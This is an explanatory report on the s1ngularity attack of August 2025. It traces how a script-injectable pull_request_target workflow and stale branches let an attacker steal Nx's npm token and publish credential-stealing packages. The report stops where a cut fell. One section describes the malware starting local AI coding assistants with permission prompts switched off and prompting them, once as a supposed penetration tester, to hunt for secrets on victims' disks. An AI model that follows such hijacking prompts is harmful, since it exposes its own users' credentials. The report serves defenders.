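# How attackers compromised the Nx npm publishing pipeline in the s1ngularity attack of August 2025

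## How Nx released its packages, and the flawed workflow added on 21 August 2025

The s1ngularity attack was a theft of passwords, keys and other credentials from software developers in August 2025. It worked through Nx, a popular tool for building and testing JavaScript projects. On 26 August an attacker published malicious versions of Nx and several companion packages under the Nx team's own name. The malicious code searched the computers of people who installed it and posted what it found in public repositories on GitHub, with "s1ngularity-repository" in their names. Nx had about 6 million installs a week, according to Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, the postmortem that Nx published in September 2025. (Gooding (2025), in *Nx Investigation Reveals GitHub Actions Workflow Exploit Led to npm Token Theft*, written for the security company Socket, puts it at 4.6 million weekly downloads; the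 two figures may cover different sets of packages.)

The attacker got in through a small automation file that the Nx team had added to its repository five days before the malicious releases. The file checked that contributors worded the titles of their proposed changes correctly.

### Packages, tokens and workflows

JavaScript developers install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, from the public npm registry. Anyone who publishes a new version of a package has to prove to npm that they have the right to do so. In August 2025 Nx did this with an npm token, a secret string that lets anyone who holds it, including a thief, publish packages under the owner's name.

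Nx's source code is in a public repository on GitHub, and the team released its packages from there through GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. A GitHub Actions workflow is a file in a repository that tells GitHub which commands to run when an event occurs, such as a new release or a new proposal from a contributor. GitHub sends the job to a runner, a machine that carries out the commands and reports back. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) notes that the runner may also write its results into the repository if it has permission. Nx made its releases with a workflow named publish.yml, and the team stored the npm token in the repository's secrets so that this workflow could use it. As a result, anyone who gained access to the repository could publish to npm, which Strumpflohner later described as Nx's "one critical mistake".

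A workflow also needs a credential to act on the GitHub repository, so GitHub creates a temporary one, called a GITHUB_TOKEN, for each run. The token covers only the repository that contains the workflow and expires when the workflow finishes, as Lobacevski (2021) explained in *Keeping your GitHub Actions and workflows secure Part 2*, a post for GitHub's security research team. A job with a read-only token can download the code and test it, while a job with a read/write token can also create branches, change files and start other workflows.

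On a public project, strangers trigger some of these runs. A contributor makes a fork (a copy of the repository under their own account), changes the copy, and opens a pull request (PR), a proposal to merge the changes into a particular branch of the main repository, called the target branch. Maintainers often test these proposals automatically, which means running code that nobody on the team has read yet. The usual trigger for these tests is `pull_request`. With this trigger, GitHub also takes the workflow file from the proposed merge, so a stranger can rewrite the workflow's instructions as well as the code.

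GitHub gives such runs almost nothing worth stealing. *Securely using pull_request_target*, published by GitHub, states that a run that starts this way from a fork gets a read-only GITHUB_TOKEN and no other secrets. GitHub (2021) stated that pull requests from public forks receive a read token regardless of the project's own settings.

### The title check

At 4:31 PM on 21 August (all times here are US Eastern), the Nx team merged PR 32458, according to Nx's security advisory, GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c. The advisory's full text appears in OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities. This routine change added a workflow to check the title of each pull request against the team's format for commit messages, the short descriptions attached to code changes. The workflow file's name, pr-title-validation.yml, comes from a later report by GitHub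 Security Lab. Nx's *21.4.1 (2025-08-22)* (2025), the release notes of the following day, gives the change one line in a list of new features.

One step in the workflow printed the title to the log:

```
echo "Validating PR title: ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}"
```

Here "echo" is the command for printing text in the shell, the program that reads and runs typed commands, and the expression in double braces stands for the title. GitHub first replaces the expression with the title, character for character, and puts the result into a temporary shell script, as GitHub's *Script injections* explains. The shell then starts and reads that script, in which nothing separates the team's words from the stranger's. Most people would instead read the line as an instruction to start "echo" and give it the title as a piece of text.

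A title like "fix a typo in the docs" does no harm here, because the shell just prints it. But some characters have a special meaning in a shell. One notation makes the shell run the enclosed text as a command and insert the output, even inside double quotation marks. A title can also contain a quotation mark that closes the quoted text early. The quotation marks around the title therefore don't stop it from running commands. Anyone who could open a pull request, which on a public project means anyone with a GitHub account, could put a command in the title and have GitHub's runner execute it. This is usually called script injection.

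The safe version is hardly longer. The workflow stores the title in an environment variable, a named value kept outside the script, and the script prints the variable. The shell then treats the title as text, not as part of the program. Lobacevski recommended this method in January 2021, and one of the unsafe examples in that post was a step that checked issue titles. GitHub's documentation page on script injection uses a check on pull request titles as its example, which is close to what Nx wanted its workflow to do.

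*GitHub Actions learnings from the recent nx hack* (Houwing, 2025), an article for the consultancy Xebia, reproduces another vulnerable step from the same workflow. This step copied both the title and the description of the pull request into a temporary file using the same unsafe substitution. The advisory covers only the title. If Houwing's copy is accurate, fixing the "echo" line alone would have left a second way in, with more room for injected code because a description can run to many lines.

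### What the trigger and the old default added

The injection alone would have given an attacker very little. Under the pull_request trigger, a stranger can already run commands on the runner by editing the workflow file in the fork, but they get only a temporary machine and a read-only token, with no secrets. A command injected through the pull request title would have had the same limits.

The Nx workflow did not use pull_request, however. It used pull_request_target, which runs on a pull request with the privileges of the main repository. GitHub introduced this trigger in August 2020 to get rid of a real nuisance. The restrictions on forks, GitHub (2020) conceded, made common chores such as labeling a pull request or commenting on it "very difficult", because both require write access. Under pull_request_target the run receives a read/write token and access to secrets, and in exchange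 GitHub ignores the stranger's version of the workflow and takes the file from the main repository. The stranger can set off the run, but the team has written every instruction in it. GitHub still regards the trigger as safe when a workflow keeps to that bargain, though it has since restricted its use. (In August 2025 GitHub took the file from the pull request's target branch, which is why leftover copies on old branches would matter so much a few days later.)

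Script injection lets anyone who opens a pull request put a command in its title and have it run with the main repository's privileges, even though the workflow file comes from Nx. The title check did not need a powerful credential, but this offered no protection, because a determined attacker can extract the repository token from the runner whether or not the workflow refers to it, as Lobacevski had pointed out in 2021. The trigger alone would not have given an attacker a way to reach that token; the workflow also had to run outside text as a command.

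The title check apparently did not need the pull_request_target trigger. According to the advisory, the team chose it so that the check would run whenever someone created or modified a pull request, and missed GitHub's warning about its elevated permissions. The ordinary pull_request trigger responds to the same events. Houwing concluded that the attack could not have happened with pull_request, which seems right for this route into the repository.

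GitHub's warning may have been easier to miss than it sounds. As Houwing quotes it, GitHub told maintainers not to "check out, build, or run untrusted code from the pull request". A maintainer could believe that a workflow that only prints a title complies. Most writing about the trigger covers attacks in which a privileged workflow downloads and runs a stranger's code, which GitHub calls a "pwn request". Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) also calls the Nx attack a pwn request, but it fits GitHub's definition only loosely because, by Nx's account, the hostile text came in through the title.

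What an attacker could do with the token depended on a much older setting. GitHub originally gave workflow tokens read and write access to everything in the repository by default. In April 2021, it added a setting that let administrators choose narrower access, but left the default unchanged. On 2 February 2023, GitHub (2023) called the old default "too permissive" and switched to read-only tokens. Existing repositories and organizations kept their settings, and new repositories in existing organizations inherited the organization's setting, so the change did not automatically protect the oldest projects, which often had the most users.

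Nx was one of them. Its repository still had the original read/write setting, which Strumpflohner counts among the conditions that made the attack possible. The Nx team's advisory, by contrast, attributed the write access to the trigger alone. The team could have restricted the token in the repository's settings or in the workflow file itself, where a few lines under "permissions" override the default. Houwing believes a read-only default would have stopped the attacker from starting the publishing workflow, even with the injection and the trigger both in place.

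Nx had protected master, its main branch, and other important branches against direct changes, so the title check's token could not have rewritten them. But the token could still create a new branch and start publish.yml, which was enough for the attack.

### The Claude Code label and the first public warning

Two writers who looked at PR 32458 reported that it carried the label "Generated with Claude Code", which refers to Anthropic's coding agent. One of them, Houwing, took this to mean that AI had generated the workflow. The other, in the blog post *Analysis of the NPM s1ngularity attack*, blamed the tool for ignoring GitHub's warning and the human in the loop for either ignoring it too or not knowing about it. The security company Snyk was more cautious, writing in a 1 September update to *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025) that the contribution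 "is estimated to have been generated by Claude Code", without giving the basis for the estimate. These three reports are probably not independent, since they may all rely on the same label.

If the label is accurate, somebody used Claude Code to prepare the change. The label doesn't show which lines the tool wrote, what the developer asked it to do, or who chose pull_request_target. All pull requests at Nx require explicit review and approval from one or more designated owners, according to Strumpflohner, and the team merged this one. Neither the advisory nor the postmortem blames an AI tool for the workflow, and any mention of AI in them concerns the malicious packages.

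The mistake could have happened without AI. Lobacevski was finding similar injection flaws in published GitHub automation by January 2021, well before coding agents were in common use. Houwing makes the more practical complaint that no software checked the workflow either. GitHub's code scanning can detect script injection and is free for public repositories, but a project has to switch it on, and Nx had not yet done so.

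Someone outside the team noticed the problem the same evening. At 10:48 PM, a little over six hours after the merge, a post on X warned that the new workflow contained an injection flaw. Gooding identifies its author as the security researcher Adnan Khan. (A week later Khan and Brian Kohan also alerted developers to a second wave of attacks that used the leaked credentials, as StepSecurity, another security company, recorded.)

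People disagree about whether Khan should have posted it in public. Gooding calls such posts fairly common in open source and sees arguments on both sides. Public attention puts immediate pressure on maintainers, and Nx did remove the workflow from master the next day. But Khan also explained how someone could use the flaw to steal an npm token, which in Gooding's view "effectively gave attackers a head start". A private report would have avoided that, but Nx did not make private reporting easy, since the team added a file with instructions for it only after the attack.

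It is hard to tell how much of a head start the post gave the attacker. The first commit that Nx later traced to the attacker dates from 4:50 PM on 24 August, less than three days after the post, so the attacker may have read it. But the workflow had been public since the afternoon of the 21st, and the attacker could equally well have found it by monitoring public repositories for careless new workflows. Gooding offers no evidence for either explanation.

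## The incomplete fix and the theft of the npm token, 22 to 24 August 2025

The Nx team noticed Khan's post at 3:17 PM on Friday 22 August, sixteen and a half hours after it went up. At 3:45 PM, after what Nx later called "a cursory review", the team removed the title check from master, where the flawed file had been for about 23 hours. At 3:52 PM it turned on CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, which reported no critical vulnerabilities, according to the advisory.

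The clean scan meant little because the team had deleted the flawed file from master seven minutes earlier, and Nx mentions no scan of other branches. CodeQL may not even have covered workflow files that afternoon. Houwing notes that GitHub had only recently added support for them and that maintainers had to switch it on.

By then the team understood that an outsider could run commands through a pull request title. It did not see how this could expose any secrets, since the title check had none, and it expected the deletion to disable the workflow completely. Both beliefs were wrong, and the npm token would have been safe if either had been right.

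### What a workflow without secrets could still reach

The team was right that the title check had no direct access to the npm token. As Houwing explains, a run under pull_request_target can use the repository's secrets, but only those that its workflow file refers to, and the title check's file referred to none.

They would have found the run's GITHUB_TOKEN, though, and that was enough to start publish.yml, which did have the npm token. Nx called publish.yml its "most permissive pipeline" and had taken care to keep outsiders away from it. A copy run in a stranger's fork would get none of Nx's secrets, but a run started with the title check's token took place in the main repository and had access to them. A quick review of the title check alone could easily miss this danger, because it came from the two files in combination.

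### Why deleting the file from master was not enough

Each branch of a repository has its own version of every file, including workflows, so when the Nx team deleted the title check from master, the copies on other branches remained.

In August 2025, GitHub ran pull_request_target workflows from a pull request's target branch, which was chosen by whoever opened the pull request. An outsider could therefore run the title check that had been deleted from master by opening a pull request against a branch that still had it. Nobody had to merge the pull request or even look at it, because GitHub started the check as soon as the pull request was opened.

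Nx believes that the attacker did this with an "outdated" branch, which it does not name. The title check had existed only since Thursday afternoon, so a branch that had not been updated for months would not have contained it. The branch had probably split off from master, or taken in master's latest changes, during the 23 hours when the file was there. It could also have been the branch on which the team originally wrote the workflow.

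Other projects had made the same mistake. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* announced a rule that took effect on 8 December 2025, and acknowledged that attackers had already exploited old copies of workflows that maintainers had fixed on the default branch (the main branch, called master at Nx). Under the new rule, GitHub always takes pull_request_target workflows from the default branch, a behaviour it described as closer to what developers expect of a fix. The Nx team's assumption on 22 August was therefore natural, but the team could easily have disproved it with a test pull request against another branch, which would have triggered the deleted check.

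A small addition to the original file, a branch filter, would have made the stale copies harmless. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* explains that such a filter limits a workflow to pull requests that target particular branches. GitHub Security Lab, which later found the title check on branches the team had missed, pointed out that the workflow had no such filter. If the team had limited the title check to master, every leftover copy would have had the same limit, and a pull request to any other branch would not have started it.

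### How the attacker got the npm token

The attack began on Sunday 24 August, about 49 hours after the fix, with a commit (a saved set of changes to the code) that Nx dates to 4:50 PM. The commit would make publish.yml send the npm token to a webhook, a web address that accepts data from other programs, when the workflow ran. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the webhook was at webhook.site, a public service where anyone can set one up. The commit was harmless by itself because the attacker still had no way to run it with access to Nx's secrets.

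At 5:04 PM the attacker opened a pull request with a command in its title. GitHub ran the old title check, the shell executed the command, and the command extracted the run's GITHUB_TOKEN. The attacker then used this token to start publish.yml against the malicious commit.

The publish.yml workflow could be started this way only because it included workflow_dispatch, a trigger that lets someone start a workflow by hand or through GitHub's API. Nx maintainers used the trigger to publish a test release of a pull request by entering its number, or to do a dry run, which publishes nothing, by leaving the number out. The same file handled Nx's regular releases and its scheduled canary releases, which are early test versions.

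GitHub normally does not start new workflow runs in response to events caused with a GITHUB_TOKEN, which keeps workflows from triggering each other endlessly. The regular release trigger in publish.yml would therefore have been useless to the attacker, and the scheduled runs used the code on master. But in September 2022 GitHub announced an exception for workflow_dispatch, the manual trigger, which a GITHUB_TOKEN could now use to start workflows. The exception let projects store fewer long-lived credentials. On the day of the announcement, *Changeset 54108* (desrosj, 2022) used it to remove a personal access token from WordPress's build tools, since such a token belongs to an individual and eventually expires. The exception also let anyone who stole a GITHUB_TOKEN with write access start any workflow that had a manual trigger.

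### Why the protection of master did not help

Branch protection stopped the attacker from changing the code on master, but they could run publish.yml from a new, unprotected branch instead. GitHub lets whoever starts a workflow through workflow_dispatch choose the branch, and the run uses that branch's code. The workflow file must also exist on the default branch, and publish.yml did.

GitHub makes repository secrets, such as Nx's npm token, available to workflows on any branch. It also offers environment secrets, which a project can restrict to chosen branches or release only after a person approves. If Nx had kept the npm token in an environment limited to the protected master branch, a workflow on the attacker's branch could not have read it.

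The build and publish jobs in publish.yml also ran only if the repository belonged to nrwl, the GitHub account of the company behind Nx. This kept them from running in forks, but the attacker's run passed the check because it took place in nrwl's own repository. Houwing doubts that stricter conditions in the file, such as a list of permitted users, would have stopped someone who could already write to the repository.

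The attacker did not have to edit publish.yml either, because many workflow steps call scripts from elsewhere in the repository. A run that uses the attacker's branch also uses the attacker's versions of those scripts. According to Strumpflohner, the attacker replaced one of Nx's scripts with a malicious one.

That was enough because publish.yml exposed the npm token to every script that the publish job called. Houwing's excerpts show that the file placed the token in an environment variable for the whole job, although only the step that uploads packages needed it. The excerpts also suggest that the token was available even in a dry run, so the attacker would not have had to request a real release to get it.

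Changing a script also avoided a restriction on the stolen GITHUB_TOKEN, which cannot add, change or delete workflow files, according to *Who can manually trigger a workflow using workflow_dispatch*, a discussion in GitHub's community forum. GitHub treats scripts as ordinary files. Houwing sketched a version of the attack in which the intruder overwrites publish.yml, a workflow file, on a new branch. That version would probably have failed with the GITHUB_TOKEN alone.

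By 5:11 PM the attacker was removing the evidence. Nx's advisory lists the deletion of a "publish.yml workflow" at that time. This presumably means GitHub's record of the run, since publish.yml itself stayed in the repository and Strumpflohner writes that the attacker deleted branches and workflow runs. The npm token must have left the runner before this cleanup, within the seven minutes after the pull request appeared.

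The job may have taken much less than seven minutes. Houwing thinks an attacker who had worked out the steps and rehearsed them in a private test repository could finish in seconds. GitHub would also have attributed anything the attacker did with the GITHUB_TOKEN to github-actions[bot], the account used for routine automation, so the activity would not have stood out. Nobody at Nx noticed it until 27 August.

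### Where Nx's two accounts differ

Nx's advisory and postmortem differ slightly on the order of events in the theft. According to the postmortem, the attacker opened the pull request, stole the GITHUB_TOKEN, and then used it to create a branch with the malicious script. The advisory dates the malicious commit to fourteen minutes before the pull request.

The advisory is also inconsistent about where the commit came from. According to its 4:50 PM entry, the attacker made a commit "to the nrwl/nx repo", which an outsider could not have done before stealing the token, but the 5:11 PM entry places the commit in a fork. *Malicious nx packages used in two waves of supply chain attack*, a DevOps.com article from the week of the attack, quotes an earlier wording in which Nx wrote that the pull request, too, "was created from a fork". The current entry on the pull request no longer mentions a fork.

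The two accounts are consistent if the attacker first made the commit in a fork, then opened a pull request that contained it, and finally used the stolen token to create a branch in the main repository that pointed to the same commit. A Git branch is a movable label on a commit, so it can be newer than the commit it points to. GitHub also displays commits from forks under the main repository's web address, which may be why Nx wrote that the attacker had committed to nrwl/nx. This is an inference, since neither account explicitly describes the sequence.

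The 4:50 PM time for the commit may be less reliable than the other two times. Nx attributes the entries for 5:04 and 5:11 PM to GitHub's audit logs, which record who did what in the repository, but doesn't cite them for the commit. A commit's date normally comes from the computer of the person who made it, and that person can set it to anything.

Nx had to reconstruct much of the rest. The logs showed that the pull request had been created and the publish.yml run deleted, and Nx could link both events to the malicious commit. The commit survived and showed how the npm token was meant to reach the webhook. But the pull request, which would have been the best evidence of the target branch, had disappeared (Nx does not say who deleted it). In the advisory, Nx therefore writes "we believe" when it describes the outdated branch, the use of the GITHUB_TOKEN to start publish.yml, and the way the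 attacker obtained the npm token. The team successfully reproduced the attack on 27 August, which showed that this route worked. That strongly supports Nx's account but does not prove that the attacker followed the route in every detail.

In the postmortem Nx published on 5 September, Strumpflohner gave the same account without these qualifications. Nx may have had better grounds for certainty by then, because outsiders, who are thanked in the postmortem, had helped the team reconstruct the events, but the postmortem does not include those grounds. Both accounts describe the same main chain from the pull request title through publish.yml to the npm token, and the disagreement over the branch and the commit does not affect it.

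The postmortem's claim that Nx's "publishing process itself wasn't breached" is more questionable. The attacker ran publish.yml with altered code and used it to steal the npm token that Nx published with. That is a breach of the publishing process by any ordinary meaning of the word, and the postmortem itself describes it a few paragraphs later. The claim is true of the malicious releases, which the attacker published directly to npm with the stolen token. Nx could tell that these releases had not gone through publish.yml because they lacked provenance, the signed statement of which repository and workflow built a package. Nx's advisory describes the attack better, explaining that the attacker used publish.yml to get the token but not to release the malicious packages.

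The first malicious release came at 6:32 PM on 26 August, 49 hours after the theft, and the npm token remained valid throughout. If the team had replaced it on 22 August, when they read Khan's warning, the attacker would have stolen the new one on 24 August. Replacing it on 25 August would have made the stolen copy useless, but the team did not yet know about the theft.

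## The malicious packages and the exposure through Nx Console, 26 and 27 August 2025

On the evening of Tuesday 26 August, the attacker used the stolen npm token to publish 19 malicious versions of eight Nx packages in just over two hours. The first appeared at 6:32:25 PM, according to *nx Build System Compromised Targeting Linux and MacOS developers*, an analysis by the security company SafeDep. The times in the table come from Nx's advisory.

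| Package | Malicious version | Published, 26 August | Removal by npm |
|---|---|---|---|
| nx | 21.5.0 | 6:32 PM | 10:44 PM |
| nx | 20.9.0 | 6:39 PM | 10:44 PM |
| nx | 20.10.0 | 7:54 PM | 10:44 PM |
| nx | 21.6.0 | 7:54 PM | 10:44 PM |
| nx | 20.11.0 | 8:16 PM | 10:44 PM |
| nx | 21.7.0 | 8:17 PM | 10:44 PM |
| nx | 20.12.0 | 8:37 PM | 10:44 PM |
| nx | 21.8.0 | 8:37 PM | 10:44 PM |
| @nx/devkit, @nx/js, @nx/node, @nx/workspace | 21.5.0 | 6:32 PM | 10:44 PM |
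| @nx/devkit, @nx/js, @nx/node, @nx/workspace | 20.9.0 | 6:39 PM or 8:42 PM | 10:44 PM |
| @nx/eslint | 21.5.0 | 6:32 PM | 10:44 PM |
| @nx/key, @nx/enterprise-cloud | 3.2.0 | 6:32 PM | 6:20 AM, 27 August |

Nx's advisory gives two different release times for version 20.9.0 of the four plugins. Its timeline puts their release at 6:39 PM, together with nx 20.9.0, but its list of affected versions gives 8:42 PM, which would make them the last malicious releases of the night. The plugins' 21.5.0 versions came out together with nx 21.5.0, which supports the earlier time. But 8:42 is unlikely to be a typo for 6:39, so it may come from a real record. The difference matters mainly to someone who installed one of these plugins between the two times.

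### Why the attacker published in two version lines

A JavaScript project usually states a range of versions it accepts, such as any version of Nx 20 from 20.8 onward. On a fresh install, the package manager (npm or a similar program) picks the newest version in that range. It doesn't move the project from Nx 20 to Nx 21, because a change in the first number means existing code may stop working. Malicious 21.x releases alone would therefore have missed projects still on Nx 20, but the attacker also published malicious 20.x releases and so reached both groups. Many projects also keep a lockfile, which records the exact versions they use. Those projects would have picked up a malicious version only when somebody updated Nx.

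Users had little reason to suspect the version numbers. Nx had released a genuine test version of 21.5.0 six days earlier, with its own release notes, *21.5.0-beta.0 (2025-08-20)* (2025), so a finished 21.5.0 was the obvious next release.

The attacker published eight malicious versions of nx, apparently because they kept changing the code. Two would have been enough to cover both release lines, but npm does not let anyone overwrite a published version, so each change needed a new version number. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, a report by the security company Wiz, identifies at least three variants of the malicious script.

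### Why npm accepted the releases

npm had no reason to reject these releases, because the token was valid and carried the right to publish. Nx did require two-factor authentication, in which a person confirms a login with a second proof such as a code from a phone. But the advisory explains that maintainers needed it only to log in to their npm accounts, not to publish. The attacker never had to log in. Projects give tokens to automated jobs so that the jobs can publish without a person there to type in a code, and a thief gets the same convenience.

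The malicious versions also lacked the provenance statement that Nx had attached to its recent releases. Anyone who compared 21.5.0 with the previous version could have noticed this, but few people check, and Strumpflohner points out that npm installs packages even if they have no provenance statement.

### What the postinstall script did

npm allows a package to include a postinstall script, which runs automatically once the package is installed. Legitimate packages use these scripts for setup work, such as preparing files for a particular operating system. The malicious versions used one called telemetry.js, a name that suggests harmless usage statistics. A victim did not have to run Nx at all, since installing it was enough.

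StepSecurity found that the script quit immediately on Windows, so it harmed only people on macOS and Linux. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, studied the stolen data and found that 85% of the infected systems ran macOS (*The Nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak*, 2025).

The script first copied the machine's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys for online services. It also ran GitHub's command-line tool to get the user's GitHub token and read npm's configuration file, which may contain an npm token.

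The script then looked for three AI assistants that developers run from the command line: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q. If it found one, it started it with permission requests switched off and told the assistant to search the disk and write the paths of interesting files to a list. The first prompt targeted cryptocurrency wallets, private keys and similar files, while later prompts targeted configuration and text files more generally. StepSecurity's report calls this the first known case of its kind in one place and "one of the first documented cases" in another, and the second wording is safer.

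Wiz suggests that an attacker might use AI for this because it is flexible and because security software may not recognize the activity. But more things can go wrong with this approach, and many did. About half of the victims in Wiz's sample had one of the assistants installed (GitGuardian's figure is a third), and some of those installations had no working login or had run out of credit. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received, and Gemini refused a smaller share. Almost a quarter of the Gemini attempts failed because Gemini by default could only look inside the current project's folder. In many other cases the assistant searched only Nx's own folder and listed 14 or 15 harmless files.

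The attacker changed the prompt during the evening, apparently after noticing some of these problems. In nx 21.6.0 and 21.7.0, the prompt described the assistant as an authorized penetration tester, someone hired to look for security holes. Wiz found that this phrase led to refusals, and the attacker had dropped it by the final releases. The advisory reproduces another wording, which may come from nx 20.10.0, the only malicious version of nx that Wiz does not match to a prompt.

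Wiz found that the AI search worked in under a quarter of cases. GitGuardian found a similar rate, with 95 of 366 targeted systems producing the list of files, and attributed the failures largely to models that would not cooperate. That explanation seems to give the models too much credit, since missing logins and restricted folders account for many of the failures in Wiz's breakdown. Semgrep's *Security Alert* (2025) goes further and reports that researchers found Claude would refuse, citing a logged refusal that it prints. That refusal is genuine, but most of the requests to Claude in Wiz's sample did not end in one.

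The AI search added little to the theft. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in the roughly 20,000 files that the script took this way, and it found no successful theft of cryptocurrency.

The script used the victim's own GitHub token to create the public "s1ngularity-repository" in the victim's account and upload everything it had collected to it as a single file. The file was in base64, a text encoding that anyone can reverse without a password. The attacker, or anyone else, could then find the files by searching GitHub for the repository's name.

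Two days earlier, the attacker had sent Nx's npm token to a private webhook. Wiz attributes the switch to victims' GitHub accounts to the webhook service's limit of 100 records from an anonymous user, far too few for a package as popular as nx. Using the victims' accounts also saved the attacker from renting a server, which investigators might have traced. But the upload failed on any machine without a usable GitHub token. On those machines the script could still gather secrets and save some results to disk, but it published nothing, so nobody knows how many people ran it in total.

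Finally, the script added a shutdown command to two files that run whenever a user opens a new terminal. The next terminal would ask for the user's password and turn the computer off if they entered it. SafeDep notes that on a machine set up to run such commands without a password, every new terminal could cause a shutdown. The command didn't help the attackers steal anything, and it gave victims a good reason to investigate.

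### How Nx Console spread the malware to people who did not use Nx

Some victims told the Nx team that none of their projects used Nx. The team traced these cases to Nx Console, its code editor extension for working with Nx. People may install such an extension for one project and forget about it, or install it because a colleague's project recommends it.

When someone opened Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, the Nx Console extension checked the version number of the newest Nx release. It did this by installing the version of nx with npm's latest tag, which marks the version users get when they don't specify one, and then getting the version number from that copy. The installation was unnecessary, since npm can report the number without installing anything. On 26 August, it ran the malicious postinstall script. The victim only had to open the editor, and the project could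 be written in any language.

Two changes to Nx Console caused this behavior, according to a GitHub comment that StepSecurity quotes. One made the extension run the version check each time it started. The other added an option that automatically answers yes when npm asks whether to install a package. That option presumably fixed a check that got stuck waiting for an answer, but it also removed the only prompt that might have alerted a user to the installation.

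Nx says the dangerous period ran from 6:37 PM to 10:44 PM, when the latest tag pointed to a malicious version. The advisory does not explain why the period starts five minutes after the first malicious release, so someone who opened the editor at 6:35 PM would be wise to check as well. The problem affected the VS Code extension, which also runs in related editors such as Cursor, but not Nx Console for JetBrains editors. Neither the advisory nor the postmortem estimates how many victims the malware reached through the extension.

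Accounts disagree about which versions of the extension were affected. Nx's advisory gives 18.6.30 to 18.65.1, and Semgrep repeats that range. The GitHub comment quoted by StepSecurity gives 18.63.x to 18.65.x. The second range is almost certainly right, because the version check arrived with pull request 2679 in the Nx Console repository. GitHub numbers pull requests in the order people open them, and Nrwl's *Releases* shows that version 18.21.2, which is later than any 18.6 version, contained pull requests only up to number 2132. The check therefore cannot have existed in any 18.6 version. The advisory's "18.6.30" looks like a misprint for 18.63.0, which has the same digits with one dot in a different place. The printed range still includes all the affected versions, along with many harmless older ones.

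Nx learned of the problem at 3:33 AM on 27 August and released Nx Console 18.66.0, which no longer installs nx to check its version, at 8:33 AM. npm had removed the malicious versions of nx almost ten hours before this release, so the update came too late to protect anyone from them, but it closed the route to future attacks of the same kind.

Semgrep describes the cause as an auto-update feature and writes of the extension as having compromised users, which could give the impression that someone had tampered with it. Nobody had. Nx Console did what its developers had written it to do, and the harm came from the package it fetched. (A malicious version of the extension itself did appear in May 2026, in a separate attack that Nx traced to a contributor's computer.)

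### Detection and removal

A GitHub user called jahredhope reported the malware in a public issue on the Nx repository at 8:30 PM, almost two hours after the first malicious release. A second user opened another issue three minutes later. At 8:37 PM the attacker published two more versions of nx. Nobody on the Nx team saw either issue for nearly an hour and a half.

At 9:54 PM a GitHub user reported the packages to npm's support staff. A member of the Nx team noticed the issue at 9:58 PM and alerted colleagues on Slack. They then tried to reach the owner of the stolen token and the owner of Nx's npm organization, which suggests that the people who responded first could not revoke the token themselves. Strumpflohner writes that the team removed the token and had begun to withdraw the packages by hand when npm stepped in. npm removed the malicious versions of nx and five of the plugins at 10:44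 PM. It is unclear whether npm was acting on the user's report or on Nx's request.

The removal missed two packages, @nx/key and @nx/enterprise-cloud. Their malicious versions stayed on npm from 6:32 PM until 6:20 the next morning, almost 12 hours. The malicious versions of nx were available for four hours and 12 minutes, so Strumpflohner's statement that the packages were active for four hours "before being completely removed from the registry" is true of nx but not of these two.

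StepSecurity wrote that the malicious versions stayed online for "just over five hours", which does not fit either group. According to its own timeline, npm removed them at 10:44 PM Eastern time, but StepSecurity counted the attack as lasting until 11:52 PM, when the owner of Nx's organization cut off the compromised account. That was five hours and 20 minutes after the first release. This is a fair measure of how long the attacker might have been able to publish, but it may not be accurate, because npm also canceled the publishing tokens at 10:44 PM, according to Nx's advisory. The advisory separately lists the revocation of all tokens with publishing rights at 11:57 PM, without explaining what remained to revoke. Semgrep's timeline mislabels the first evening's Eastern times as Pacific, which puts them three hours off.

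### How much the attacker exposed

The theft continued after npm had removed the packages. GitGuardian dates the leaks it analyzed from 00:32:48 to 15:36:57 on 27 August, without giving a time zone. GitGuardian is a French company, and if these are Paris times, the first leak came at 6:32:48 PM Eastern on 26 August, 23 seconds after SafeDep's time for the first release. The last came at 9:37 AM on 27 August, more than three hours after npm had removed the final two packages. The later leaks probably came from copies saved in package managers' caches and in the npm mirrors that many companies run. Nx told users to clear both.

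GitGuardian found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of the repositories that the malware created, and about half of the secrets still worked when it checked. The most common kinds gave access to GitHub, npm, Amazon's cloud service and OpenAI. Wiz reported that more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked. Each of them lost at least a GitHub token, because the script needed one to create the repository.

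GitHub began hiding the repositories at 5:05 AM on 27 August, but this did not disable the credentials inside them, which anyone could have copied overnight. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens in Wiz's data still worked on the morning of 28 August. That day attackers used such tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 of these repositories, and GitGuardian counted 10,767. The share of working tokens fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked them in bulk, sometime between the evenings of 29 and 30 August.

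The npm tokens stayed valid longer. When Wiz published its analysis, more than 40% of those leaked in the first wave, almost 100 tokens, still worked. Anyone holding one with publishing rights could have published malicious versions of another project's packages, as the attacker had done with Nx.

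## Repairs, and what they did and did not prevent, August 2025 to December 2026

At 11:57 AM on 27 August 2025, before it knew how the attacker had stolen an npm token, the Nx team set all its npm packages to reject releases made with a token and moved them to a newer publishing method that doesn't need one. Strumpflohner writes that the team also disabled every publishing workflow and blocked external contributors until it understood the attack.

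That afternoon, the team worked out how the attack had happened. At 1:23 PM somebody pointed the team to the malicious commit of 24 August, and by 1:55 PM the team had matched it to workflow runs in GitHub's audit logs. At 2:50 PM the team reproduced the attack through an old branch that still had the title check. At 3:14 PM, according to the advisory text in OSV, the team rebased all the outdated branches, rebuilding each one on top of newer code. Because master no longer had the title check, the rebased branches should have lost it too.

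GitHub Security Lab later found the file still on at least two branches, 21.4.x and website-21, as described in report GHSL-2025-111. The report credits the discovery to Lobacevski, who had warned about such injections in 2021. The name 21.4.x suggests the branch for the 21.4 releases, and Nx had listed the title check among the new features of version 21.4.1 on 22 August. A team looking for outdated branches could easily skip one it had used for a release five days earlier. Security Lab called the fix insufficient but judged the remaining danger limited, because publishing to npm now required two-factor authentication.

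### What Nx put in place of the npm token

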